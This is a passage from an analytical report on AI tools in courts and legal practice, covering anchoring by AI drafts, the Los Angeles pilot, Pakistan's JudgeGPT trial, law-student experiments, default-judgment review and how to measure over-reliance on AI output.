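American researchers writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported similar effects on damages. Federal judges who first ruled on a frivolous motion claiming that a serious injury case was worth less than $75,000 awarded 29% less than judges who never saw the motion. Reviews of the wider literature also find anchoring effects. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki confirmed them for numerical decisions in law, though they think several factors may weaken them. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results from many fields, puts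 the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. It found weak or no effects when people saw a number incidentally and did not have to compare anything with it, but a judge who reviews a tool's recommendation does have to make such a comparison.

### Whether a draft works like a number

Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI first draft is an even more tempting anchor than a random number because it looks like something a lawyer would write. A lawyer who accepts the draft as her starting point also accepts its theory of the case, and all her later work is editing. Martin compares this with a senior partner reading a junior's memo. The partner is valuable because she notices what the memo left out, and Martin expects lawyers who always begin with a draft to lose that ability.

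Martin, who runs a legal AI company, cites research on the effect of numbers but no experiment on drafts. It is plausible that drafts have a similar effect, because Englich attributes the effect to which facts come to mind, and a draft can influence that too. A judge who opens the eviction file after reading "the landlord had no notice" will probably look for a repair request, fail to find one, and feel reassured.

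But unlike a throw of the dice, a draft contains reasons that the judge can test. Any influence from the dice was a mistake, but a judge who moves towards a draft that is usually right will usually improve her decision. Anchoring is a problem mainly in the minority of cases where the draft is wrong, because it makes those cases harder to notice.

There is a reasonable case for letting the AI draft first, since it saves the most writing time and judges have worked from clerks' drafts for generations. This approach suits routine orders that are easy to reverse, such as a short extension of a deadline. It is riskiest when a file contains one awkward fact that changes the result.

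### Drafting first in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began a pilot of this approach in February 2026. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, about six civil judges have a tool that condenses hundreds of pages of filings and drafts tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. The tool can imitate a judge's style from samples of her earlier writing.

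The court requires judges to review and edit every draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Learned Hand, the company that makes the tool, links each output to the source material in the case file and runs several rounds of verification, one of which checks every sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites. These checks should catch most fabricated citations and many unsupported statements, but they would not catch an omission, such as a draft that never mentions the baby's coat.

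The safeguards do not deal with anchoring either. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worries that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot said of the AI's version that "psychologically that has become your reference point". The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped with analysis and drafting. That is true, but Hochman had made the same complaint about human assistants. If he is right, judges should form a view before reading any draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

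The losing side can attack a tentative ruling at the hearing, which is one advantage it has over an internal memo. Englich's review gives a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Defence lawyers who had seen a prosecutor demand 34 months recommended higher sentences than those who had seen a demand for 12 months. None said they had meant to adapt to the prosecution. A lawyer arguing against a tentative ruling may likewise accept more of its framing than she realises.

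She may also not know that AI wrote it. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters report published by LAist, says that the court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. Judges must edit every draft, so this requirement will rarely apply. The court has given differing accounts of the pilot. Its executive officer said that six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, while a spokesperson said that it is being tested on motions already decided. The contract, worth about $314,000, allows testing on live cases. The company had published no results from its accuracy and bias tests, and the court would not describe in detail how it will decide whether to extend the tool to criminal and family cases.

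Neighbouring Riverside County uses the same product more cautiously. Its attorneys draft research memos with it, but not tentative rulings.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

Alternatively, the judge can decide first and then look at the tool's output. This lets her compare two independent assessments instead of only reacting to the tool's.

Suppose that a judge working alone would decide 80 of 100 motions correctly, that a tool would decide 90 correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on 74 motions and both be right in 72 of those. On the other 26, the tool would be right in 18 and the judge in eight. If the judge decides every motion before seeing the tool's answers, then reviews the 26 disagreements and settles 22 correctly, she ends up with 94 correct decisions. If she instead reads the tool's draft first and always accepts it, she gets 90 correct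 and doesn't find out which 26 motions she would have decided differently.

She does better than the tool alone only if she settles more than 18 of the disagreements correctly. In practice, the same motions will often be hard for both of them, so they will share more mistakes than the example assumes. She also has to study all 100 motions herself, so she loses much of the time the tool would have saved.

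Englich's review offers some indirect support for this order. When the defence spoke first and asked for one month, the size of the prosecutor's later demand no longer affected the sentence. Hearing an early number can apparently prevent a later one from having an effect. But the early number in that experiment came from the defence lawyer, not the judge, and Englich points out that it would probably bias the sentence in the defendant's favour.

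A judge's own first view could be an anchor too. *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) proposes that a tool should record a judge's tentative view after her first pass through a case and show it to her again at the end. If her final analysis matches it exactly, the judge should ask whether that reflects confidence or an untested bias. Dominguez Braswell thinks each interruption should take only seconds. She accepts that a badly designed prompt could harden a first instinct instead of testing it, and she wants evidence that the design works.

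A court could get that evidence by assigning motions at random to the two orders and comparing errors and time spent. It should also ask the judges whether they found the extra step worthwhile, because a judge who resents the step can type "deny" in the box and move on, leaving a false record that she formed an independent view.

### Criticism, or arguments for both sides

A tool that only criticises leaves the first draft to the person. Once a judge has finished her text, for example, it can point to a fact she has not addressed, a case that seems to go the other way, or a conclusion that needs another step. It cannot influence how she first saw the case, and she keeps practising writing reasons. But she has already committed herself by then, so she may dismiss a good objection, and poor objections take time to reject. Changes can also harm a good draft. In a University of Minnesota experiment,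 AI revision made some strong memos worse, so it is safer for the tool to list its objections and leave the text alone.

The AI could also set out the arguments for both sides without recommending either. Martin suggests a similar approach for lawyers, which he calls asking for the map before the draft. The lawyer asks for three fundamentally different ways to frame the problem, each with its strongest argument and most serious weakness, and tells the tool not to write a draft yet. This should help her see possibilities that a single draft would have hidden. However, Martin would then ask the AI which framing fits best, which brings back the recommendation. A judge who wants to avoid an anchor should leave that question out.

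Two-sided help can also make a weak case look strong. If the landlord has an excellent argument and the tenant a hopeless one, two columns of equal length suggest a close contest, so the tool should be free to give one side only three lines. Arguments may also do little to counter a number that the judge has already seen. In another experiment that Englich describes, participants could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones when asked, yet the prosecutor's number affected their sentences and the strength of the arguments did not.

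### Highlighting instead of summarising

The options so far all add text, but a tool can instead mark passages in the original document and leave the reader to interpret them. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared marking passages with summarising in an experiment on 206 students from nine US law schools.

Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. One was about race discrimination, one about a breached company agreement and one about debt collection. Students answered factual questions about each complaint, said whether the plaintiff should win, and explained why. Each student was randomly assigned a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The model that wrote the summaries also produced the highlighting, which was darker on words that had influenced the summary more.

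| Help | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1,338 seconds on average |
| Summary only | No measurable change in time |
| Highlighting only | 941 seconds on average, about 30% less |
| Both | Slower than highlighting alone, though the evidence for this difference is weaker |

The students who worked faster did not do worse on the factual questions, where average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. Neither form of help changed the students' views on who should win, the length of their explanations, or how often they scrolled to the end of the document. In a parallel study with the same participants, highlighting did not change the share of time readers spent on different parts of a complaint, so it does not seem to have worked by making them skip the text that was not highlighted.

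This is encouraging, but it covers only good AI output. Nielsen and colleagues chose complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated fit to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100. The experiment does not show what students would have done if the highlighting had missed the crucial paragraph. The quality tests could also have missed a small decline.

The experiment supports a serious trial of highlighting, but it does not show that summaries are useless. A one-sentence summary saying that a company tried to collect a debt with misleading information is little help to someone who has to find the company's address for service. The data date from early 2022, and a current model can write a detailed summary with a link for every statement. Such a summary might save a lot of time, but it might also omit something important.

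The main advantage of highlighting over a summary is that it leaves the full text in front of the judge. If the tool marks a sentence about parking but not one about the cold, she may still read both.

### What judges and legal writers want

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held focus groups with 12 UK judges, including five from the Supreme Court. The judges disagreed about how much help they wanted. One was sure AI could save 10% of their time by reading the paperwork and offering a short summary and "suggestion of what the right answer is". Another wanted AI to write the facts, the law and the parties' arguments, which make up about three-quarters of many English judgments, so that the judge could add the decision. Supreme Court judges mostly preferred to write everything themselves.

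The difference between appeal and trial judges comes partly from their work. An appeal court usually takes the facts as settled, and setting them out is tedious. A trial judge has to find the facts, and the trial judges who discussed this did not want to delegate it. The suggestion that would save 10% of a judge's time is also the form of help most likely to anchor the decision, so asking judges what they want is not enough to produce a safe design.

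One of the judges noted that a person searching a file already has a likely answer in mind and tends to find support for it, whereas the AI "doesn't know what you think the answer is". This is a good argument for letting a tool search independently, though it fails if the judge reveals her view in the question. Another judge feared losing the habit of browsing, which can turn up a document that does not fit. Highlighting preserves that habit better than a summary does. The group of judges was small and senior, with only one from the county court, and some of their complaints about made-up cases and bad summaries concern older tools.

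Lawyers differ on whether to use AI before or after doing their own reading and writing. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years' experience. Four used AI summaries as a first read, while three used AI only after reading a document themselves, to confirm their understanding. One identified the difficult passages first and then asked the AI about them, avoiding summaries of the whole document for fear of losing critical detail. Another wrote in their own style and then had AI reformat the text.

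Swoopes and colleagues also showed the participants a prototype that fades less important words but keeps every sentence in place. Many expected it to speed up their reading, and some wanted to know how it chose which words to fade. One said approvingly, "this is basically sparing me from doing the first reading". That comment is a warning, because the designers meant to keep the reader in touch with the original, and someone who reads only the dark words has made a summary from words the tool selected. The participants saw a demonstration on computer science papers, and might react differently after a month with real contracts.

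### One screen for a contested motion

Suppose the landlord in the eviction case asks for judgment without a trial. His motion argues that the tenant has no evidence that he knew about the heating. The tenant opposes it, but her short reply mentions "messages in January" without giving a page. The judge must decide whether there is enough evidence of notice to justify a trial. A sensible screen could take her through six steps, with each panel opening only when she has finished the one before:

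1. **The parties' own words.** The screen shows the motion, the reply and the full file, with no AI text. The judge types the question she has to decide in one sentence. She does this first because any search or summary depends on how someone frames the question.
2. **A marked file.** The tool highlights passages that bear on her question and on each party's version of it, so that a mistake in her framing does not hide the evidence. The message about the cold should now stand out on page 87. She can see the whole page, and the tool also opens three unmarked pages at random, which gives her some idea of what it misses.
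3. **A private first view.** She records which way she is leaning, the fact that matters most, and what would change her mind. She writes this before the tool presents any argument, so that she has a view to compare with it. The last item is there to stop her first view from hardening. Court managers cannot open the note, which, as Dominguez Braswell argues, deserves the same protection as a draft opinion.
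4. **The case on each side.** The tool sets out the best argument for each party, with links to the file and no recommendation. It starts with the side she is leaning against, because she has already thought about the other one.
5. **Her decision and reasons.** She chooses the result and writes the paragraph on notice herself. The tool drafts the procedural history, where there is little to decide and a mistake is easy to check.
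6. **Questions about the draft.** The tool lists up to five facts or authorities that her draft does not deal with, and it cannot edit her text. The limit keeps trivial objections from burying a serious one. Her first view then reappears beside the decision, and she adds a line on why she changed her mind or did not.

If the note, the two arguments and the final questions take 15 minutes, highlighting would have to save about 8% of the three hours spent reading the file in the earlier example to make up that time, much less than the 30% it saved the students. A judge with 30 short motions in a morning could not follow all six steps. She should keep the third, even if she writes only a few words, and drop the fourth unless the tool would have decided the motion differently.

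If the landlord also asks for $3,600 in arrears, the tool should not display a total until the judge has worked one out from the rent ledger. She will already have seen the landlord's figure when she read his motion in the first step, but she can check it against the ledger. There is no comparable record for a claim for the distress of living without heating, so the court could ask the judge to write down a range before she opens the page that states how much the tenant wants.

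## Measuring what people gain from AI help

A judge who spends 15 extra minutes forming her own view before seeing the tool's arguments should gain something from doing so. To find out whether she does, a court has to decide what counts as a gain. It could count the cases it finishes, the decisions it gets right, or the people it helps who would otherwise have gone without.

### What to count

These measures can move in opposite directions, so a tool can look like a success on one and a failure on another. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases a month and gets 10 wrong. With a drafting tool, she decides 130 and gets 17 wrong. Her correct decisions rise from 90 to 113, and the parties in 30 more cases get a decision that month. But her error rate rises from 10% to 13%, and seven more people a month lose a case they should have won.

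| Gain | How to measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More cases | Cases resolved per judge, or time per task | Whether the extra cases were the easy ones |
| Better decisions | Errors against a checked answer, blind grades, or reversals on appeal | Mistakes that nobody notices or can afford to appeal |
| People newly served | Claims, defences or advice from people who previously had none | Whether the help was any good |

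A lawyer who drafts a contract 22 minutes faster may charge her client less, take on another client or go home earlier. A trial that measures only the time saved cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

The best trials so far measure speed and quality, and none directly counts the people who were newly able to get legal help. They also measure only how people perform with the AI tool, so they cannot show whether anyone became better or worse at working without it.

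### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, and 2.26 million cases were pending there in 2024, 82% of them in trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and enrolled 1,559 trial judges, about half of the national total. Random assignment put the judges into three groups:

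- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work;
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 received only the general course.

The groups are so unequal because the academy, facing high demand, asked for more places in the first one.

JudgeGPT is a RAG system. It turns a judge's question into search terms and searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, split into passages of several hundred words. It ranks the passages by how well their words match the search terms, then sends the best ten and the question to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The answer has footnotes that open the passages, so the judge can compare them with the answer. Hidden instructions require the model to cite only cases it has received. Matching words works well for a statute number, but it may fail when a judge asks about a cold flat and the leading precedent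 discusses "habitability".

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and repeatedly checked its output against the sources. The other two groups had the same number of lectures on broader subjects such as search tools and machine learning.

Training greatly increased use of the tool. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 more times than the group without access and sent 212 more prompts. Judges who had the tool but took only the general course logged in 10 more times than that group and sent 25 more prompts. The groups started at different times, so comparing each judge's first 40 weeks is fairer. In that period, the trained judges averaged nearly 60 logins and the other judges with access about 20. Some of the trained judges'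 use was for homework that required AI.

The team estimated that a district where 20% of judges had received the early training (the median share) resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have if none had. That is 6.3% of the average district's yearly total of about 29,200. Appeals fell by less than 1%, from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. In a later survey, judges with the tool did not report longer hours or a heavier workload than judges without it.

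### What the judges asked for

The platform stored every prompt, which gives a better view of delegation than a survey would. Nearly 60% of prompts sought information, such as precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to carry it out, for example by simplifying a finished judgment for the parties. In another fifth, the judge delegated the substance itself. One judge, for example, described a smuggling case and asked whether the accused was entitled to bail.

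By contrast, 1.8% of the US federal judges in the Northwestern survey said they used AI to make decisions. The two countries and their tools differ, but judges may also delegate more than they would tell a researcher or even notice, since a judge who asks AI about bail may think of it as research.

Mehmood and colleagues had an LLM classify the judges' logged prompts without showing it the tool's answers, so the figures measure what judges requested, not what they adopted. The judge in the smuggling case, for example, may have read the answer, disagreed and refused bail for his own reasons.

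Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where the team considered invented answers most likely. The training may still have increased how often judges delegated. If a fifth of prompts were delegation in both groups, a judge with 212 prompts would have delegated about 42 times and a judge with 25 prompts five times. A court that monitors delegation should therefore track the number of delegation prompts as well as their share of all prompts.

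### How much weight the court results can bear

The 6.3% comes from comparing districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first wave of targeted training in March 2024. The team could not simply compare judges with and without JudgeGPT across the three groups, because the court records cover whole districts, not individual judges. The records also end in December 2024, before the team trained the two smaller groups in February 2025.

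Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. If a chief judge encouraged her colleagues to sign up and, in the same year, cleared out hundreds of dormant cases, the comparison would count some of her work as an effect of JudgeGPT. The team found no sign that districts with many trained judges had differed beforehand, and the estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time. These checks make such an explanation less likely, but they cannot rule out the effect of something else that changed in 2024 itself.

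Pakistan's district courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. If the tool had led each of the 118 districts to close 1,848 more cases, that would explain about 13% of the increase from 2023 to 2024. The estimate is right only if whatever caused the rest of the increase similarly affected districts with many trained judges and districts with few.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In their calculation of costs, Mehmood and colleagues infer that each judge with JudgeGPT resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a 33% rise on the usual 115. Yet from April to August 2024 the platform recorded only about eight conversations a month for each registered user, so each conversation would have had to produce between four and five extra resolved cases on average. A tool that the average judge opened about twice a week is unlikely to have raised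 output that much, although some conversations may have helped resolve several cases, since many cases end with a short order and a judge can reuse a good template or share it with colleagues.

A share of judges cannot be greater than one, but the paper's summary statistics give the share of trained judges a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. This may be a harmless error in one table, but if the same values entered the main calculation, a few large districts could account for much of the result. A second calculation, which uses the number of trained judges instead of their share, also finds a positive effect but is much less precise. The team's registered plan mentioned faster disposal of cases as an aim but did not list resolved cases among the primary outcomes.

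JudgeGPT may well have helped courts finish more cases, but the 6.3% figure is provisional until records for 2025 allow a better comparison. The estimated saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent on the tool is also provisional. It assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, and it omits the pay of the people who built and maintained the system.

The evidence on quality is more limited. The appeals in the data went to other judges within the same district courts. Higher courts may take years to review these cases, so nobody knows yet how many decisions they will reverse. A low appeal rate is also weak evidence of good decisions in a country where many losing parties cannot afford to appeal.

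The team used an LLM to compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the course. The LLM rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without the tool, although the estimated improvement is statistically uncertain. Two Pakistani lawyers also compared 90 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the LLM 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. The LLM was therefore nearly as good a guide to one lawyer's opinion as another lawyer would be, but this standard is not very demanding, because tossing a coin would produce agreement half the time.

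A more serious weakness is that the lawyers and the LLM read only the judgments. They had no case file, so a well-organised judgment that overlooked the tenant's message on page 87 would have impressed them. The judges also submitted the judgments themselves, through the course, and the quality comparison covers only 259 of the 1,559.

In the later survey, 55% of the control group said they used GPT or other AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever AI tools judges found for themselves, which could make JudgeGPT's benefits look smaller than they are. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* adds that the gains are probably a minimum, because JudgeGPT ran on a model that predates the current generation of reasoning models. A better model would probably write better drafts, but it would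 not make the comparison between districts more reliable.

### Two trials with law students

A smaller experiment avoids the difficulty with districts because researchers can grade each person's work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how an LLM affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, two with GPT-4 and two without AI. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had written it or whether the writer had used AI.

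| Task | Average grade without and with GPT-4 (out of 4) | Average minutes without and with GPT-4 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14, 3.31 | 161, 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00, 3.24 | 70, 48 | 32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20, 3.26 | 37, 29 | 21% |
| Memo to a client | 2.92, 2.85 | 244, 216 | 12% |

The students worked faster on every task, but only the contract improved in quality by more than chance could easily explain. GPT-4 helped least with the memo, which required students to read four cases and advise a company whether to put an allergy warning on its product. Of the four tasks, the memo probably depended most on legal judgement.

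That result is now mainly of historical interest. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two later kinds of tool on upper-level law students: Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses RAG, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They compared both with working without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The gains were especially large for complex work such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

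These percentages are not directly comparable with the time savings from GPT-4. A student who needs 32% less time for a contract can write about 47% more contracts in the same time. Measured this way, GPT-4's gains ranged from about 13% for the memo to 47% for the contract. If productivity means the amount of work done per hour, a gain of 130% cuts a two-hour task to about 52 minutes. The newer tools still look clearly better, but part of the apparent improvement comes from the change of units, and the tasks were also different.

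The reasoning model, o1-preview, deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations such as fabricated citations. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a tool combining legal sources with a reasoning model could do better than either. Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview, so a firm choosing a tool today should expect larger gains than these. The firm should be careful about applying the results to senior lawyers, who already know how to write the letter.

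### Who gains most

In several of these experiments the weakest performers gained most. Choi and colleagues tested for this by using a student's grade on one unaided task to predict her grade on another. Among students who wrote the complaint without AI, a grade one point higher on the contract predicted a grade 0.66 points higher on the complaint. Among students who had GPT-4 for the complaint, a grade one point higher on an unaided task predicted a grade only 0.16 points higher. For contracts, the figure fell from 0.56 to 0.19. GPT-4 seems to have lifted the weaker students towards the stronger ones, who gained little or nothing in quality. Strong and weak students saved about the same amount of time.

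This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured the two groups' ability on different tasks. Students who wrote the complaint without GPT-4 had done the contract unaided, so the researchers used their contract grades. Students who wrote it with GPT-4 had done only the handbook and the memo unaided, so the researchers had to rely on those grades instead. But memo grades barely predicted handbook grades, even when students did both without AI. If those two tasks are poor measures of ability, they would also predict complaint grades poorly, and the gap between strong and weak students would seem to shrink whether or not GPT-4 had helped anyone.

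Evidence from outside law makes it more plausible that less skilled people gain most from AI. Choi and colleagues describe an experiment with management consultants in which AI raised the performance of the less skilled half by 43% and of the more skilled half by 17%. In another experiment, more than 400 professionals did short writing tasks, and ChatGPT improved the quality of work by those who had started badly but not by those who had started well. The Pakistani team compared judges by age, province and familiarity with AI but not by ability, so it is unclear whether weaker judges also gain most.

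This is good for clients, because someone who can afford only an inexperienced lawyer may get a contract almost as good as one from a better lawyer. But the lawyers who gain most are probably also the least able to notice when the tool is wrong. Their supervisors may also be slower to help them, because the tool hides the differences between juniors' memos.

### Catching what overloaded courts miss

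Unlike a drafting assistant, the tool for reviewing default judgments, described at the start, is meant to find defects that court staff would find themselves if they had enough time. Defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases in California, so there is usually no opponent to point out a mistake. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends as many as 30,000 requests a year for manual review, and its research attorneys have a few minutes for each.

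In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 100 cases that debt buyers had won by default in a California court and found problems like those in the audit of 188 cases. Four cases should have ended in no judgment, for reasons such as an expired time limit or a missing document, four should have ended in a smaller award, and 37 needed corrections before judgment. A proper review might only have delayed the judgment in those 37 cases, but it would have saved the debtor money in the other eight.

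For each legal requirement, the tool finds the relevant pages and selects quotations. It then searches for each quotation in the original filing and discards any it cannot find. Finally, it recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the evidence. In an experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. They used the tool for half the reviews. The table shows how often the students and the tool reached the right answer on each requirement.

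| What the reviewer checks | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the last payment, and whether the four-year time limit had passed | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| The balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| The debtor's last known address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| The names and addresses of later owners of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
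| A contract or statement showing that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| A sworn declaration from someone who knows the records | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Whether the request stays within what the complaint asked for | 90% | 93% | 90% |

On average, students with the tool were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took about 26% less time. They usually matched or slightly beat the tool working alone, which suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes. On the last requirement, human review lowered accuracy below that of the tool alone.

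Average accuracy combines errors from rejecting good claims with errors from approving bad ones. Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good claims. Students with the tool found 67% of the defects in the debtor's address, compared with 75% for students without it, and 76% of the defects in the balance, compared with 82%. Each difference is at most two cases, so both may be due to chance. But a court that adopts the tool to protect absent debtors should track missed defects separately, since those debtors will rarely complain about them.

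The tool did help students catch the most serious defects. Of the cases that should have failed altogether, students rejected 79% without the tool and 86% with it. In a separate sample of 100 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that serious, but the court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds they checked. The unaided students had a detailed checklist and ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys had no such checklist and as little as four minutes. Much of the possible improvement may therefore come from the checklist and the extra time, while the AI may add a smaller amount and make the work faster.

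The tool is still useful, because a court with 30,000 requests cannot easily spend ten minutes on each. It helped most where a reviewer had to search many pages for one date or balance. The tool also gives absent debtors something close to the third kind of gain, because someone now looks for the defects that they or their lawyers would have raised.

However, the students used the tool for only one evening. A court attorney who has seen it give the right answer 500 times may stop opening the quotations. The team plans a year-long study in the court before any permanent use. That study should include a group of attorneys who get the checklist but no AI, because a court could start using a checklist right away.

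## Detecting over-reliance on AI output

A court attorney who has stopped opening the quotations behind a tool's recommendations looks much like one who opens them all and keeps finding the tool right, because both approve nearly everything. To tell them apart, a court needs to know what each does when the tool is wrong. It also needs to know what each does when the tool is right, because a reviewer can replace a good answer with a bad one.

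### How review can lower accuracy

A reviewer relies on the tool too much when she accepts wrong output, and too little when she rejects correct output. The second error gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like independence. In the eviction case, a judge could make the first error by signing a draft that wrongly says the landlord had no notice of the cold, or the second by distrusting the tool's correct total of $3,600 and replacing it with a wrong sum of her own.

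When a question has only two possible answers, three numbers determine how accurate the tool and the reviewer are together. The tool is right with probability *a*. The reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part covers the correct answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the errors she catches. Because there are only two possible answers, catching an error also means correcting it.

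Suppose *a* is 0.9, *c* is 0.3 and *o* is 0.05. Out of 1,000 questions, the tool gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong answers but wrongly changes 45 of the right ones, which leaves 885 right. Joint accuracy is 0.885, so the court would have made fewer mistakes by using the tool alone.

Review adds accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a* × *o*. This gets harder as tools improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. The table shows how often a reviewer who catches 30% of errors can wrongly override correct answers before her review lowers accuracy.

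| Accuracy of the tool | Errors per 1,000 answers | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.3% |

If a tool is right 99% of the time and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, she makes the results less accurate overall once she changes more than about one in 330 correct answers to wrong ones. Catching 30% of the errors may also be harder than with a less accurate tool, because the remaining errors are probably subtler and she sees them less often.

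The number of overrides is a poor measure of how good a reviewer is. The reviewer in the example overrides the tool 75 times in 1,000. A colleague who overrides it just as often, but only when it is wrong, would raise accuracy to 97.5%. High joint accuracy doesn't rule out over-reliance either. A third reviewer who catches only 10% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers reaches 90.1%, which is still higher than the first reviewer's accuracy.

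Something similar happened in the debt collection experiment described earlier. Students using the tool were worse than the tool alone at judging whether a request stayed within the complaint, but they raised accuracy from 86% to 88% when identifying the date of the last payment. That gain could have come from correcting 27% of the tool's errors and changing 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, or from correcting 45% and changing 5%. A court has to measure the two rates separately to know how its reviewers behave.

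### When review is worth having anyway

The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. In the first example, the reviewer corrects 30 mistakes and introduces 45. Her review does more good than harm if the average mistake she corrects is more than 1.5 times as serious as the average one she introduces. If she prevents 30 wrongful evictions and causes 45 short delays, the court should keep her as a reviewer.

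A reviewer may also notice that the tool's accuracy has changed. The formula assumes that accuracy is stable, but a new statute could suddenly make a tool wrong about every case of one type. A reviewer who sees the same strange reasoning in five files can have the tool switched off. The parties also get a person who has considered their case and answers for the result, which matters to many of them even if she is no more accurate than the tool. She provides these benefits only if she reads the files before signing.

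A court can also make review more accurate by having a second person check the overrides. Suppose a colleague reads the 75 cases in which the first reviewer disagreed with the tool. He restores 35 of the 45 correct answers she wrongly changed, but mistakenly undoes five of her 30 corrections. With 75 extra readings, the total rises to 915 right answers, more than the tool gets alone. The court should have him read some of the approvals as well. Otherwise reviewers would learn that only overrides are checked, and the 70 errors the first reviewer missed would go undetected.

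### What one judge did with a risk score

The best evidence on how real judges use a tool's advice comes from risk assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first field RCT of a risk assessment tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

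A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial. The judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, so the choice of which cases came with advice was effectively random. The researchers could still work out what the PSA would have recommended in the odd-numbered cases.

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
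|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. This figure overstates reliance because the judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Most of the agreement therefore came from the judge and the tool independently reaching the same answer. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which removed roughly six of the about 30 disagreements expected in every 100 cases.

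Working out whether the advice improved the decisions was harder. A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to deal with this. Because chance formed the two groups, each should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group get a signature bond and behave well, but only 57 of 100 in the other. The judge must then have demanded cash unnecessarily from about three more people in the second group.

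Using this method, the researchers found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They also estimated that always following the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people, so the judge was often right to disagree with it.

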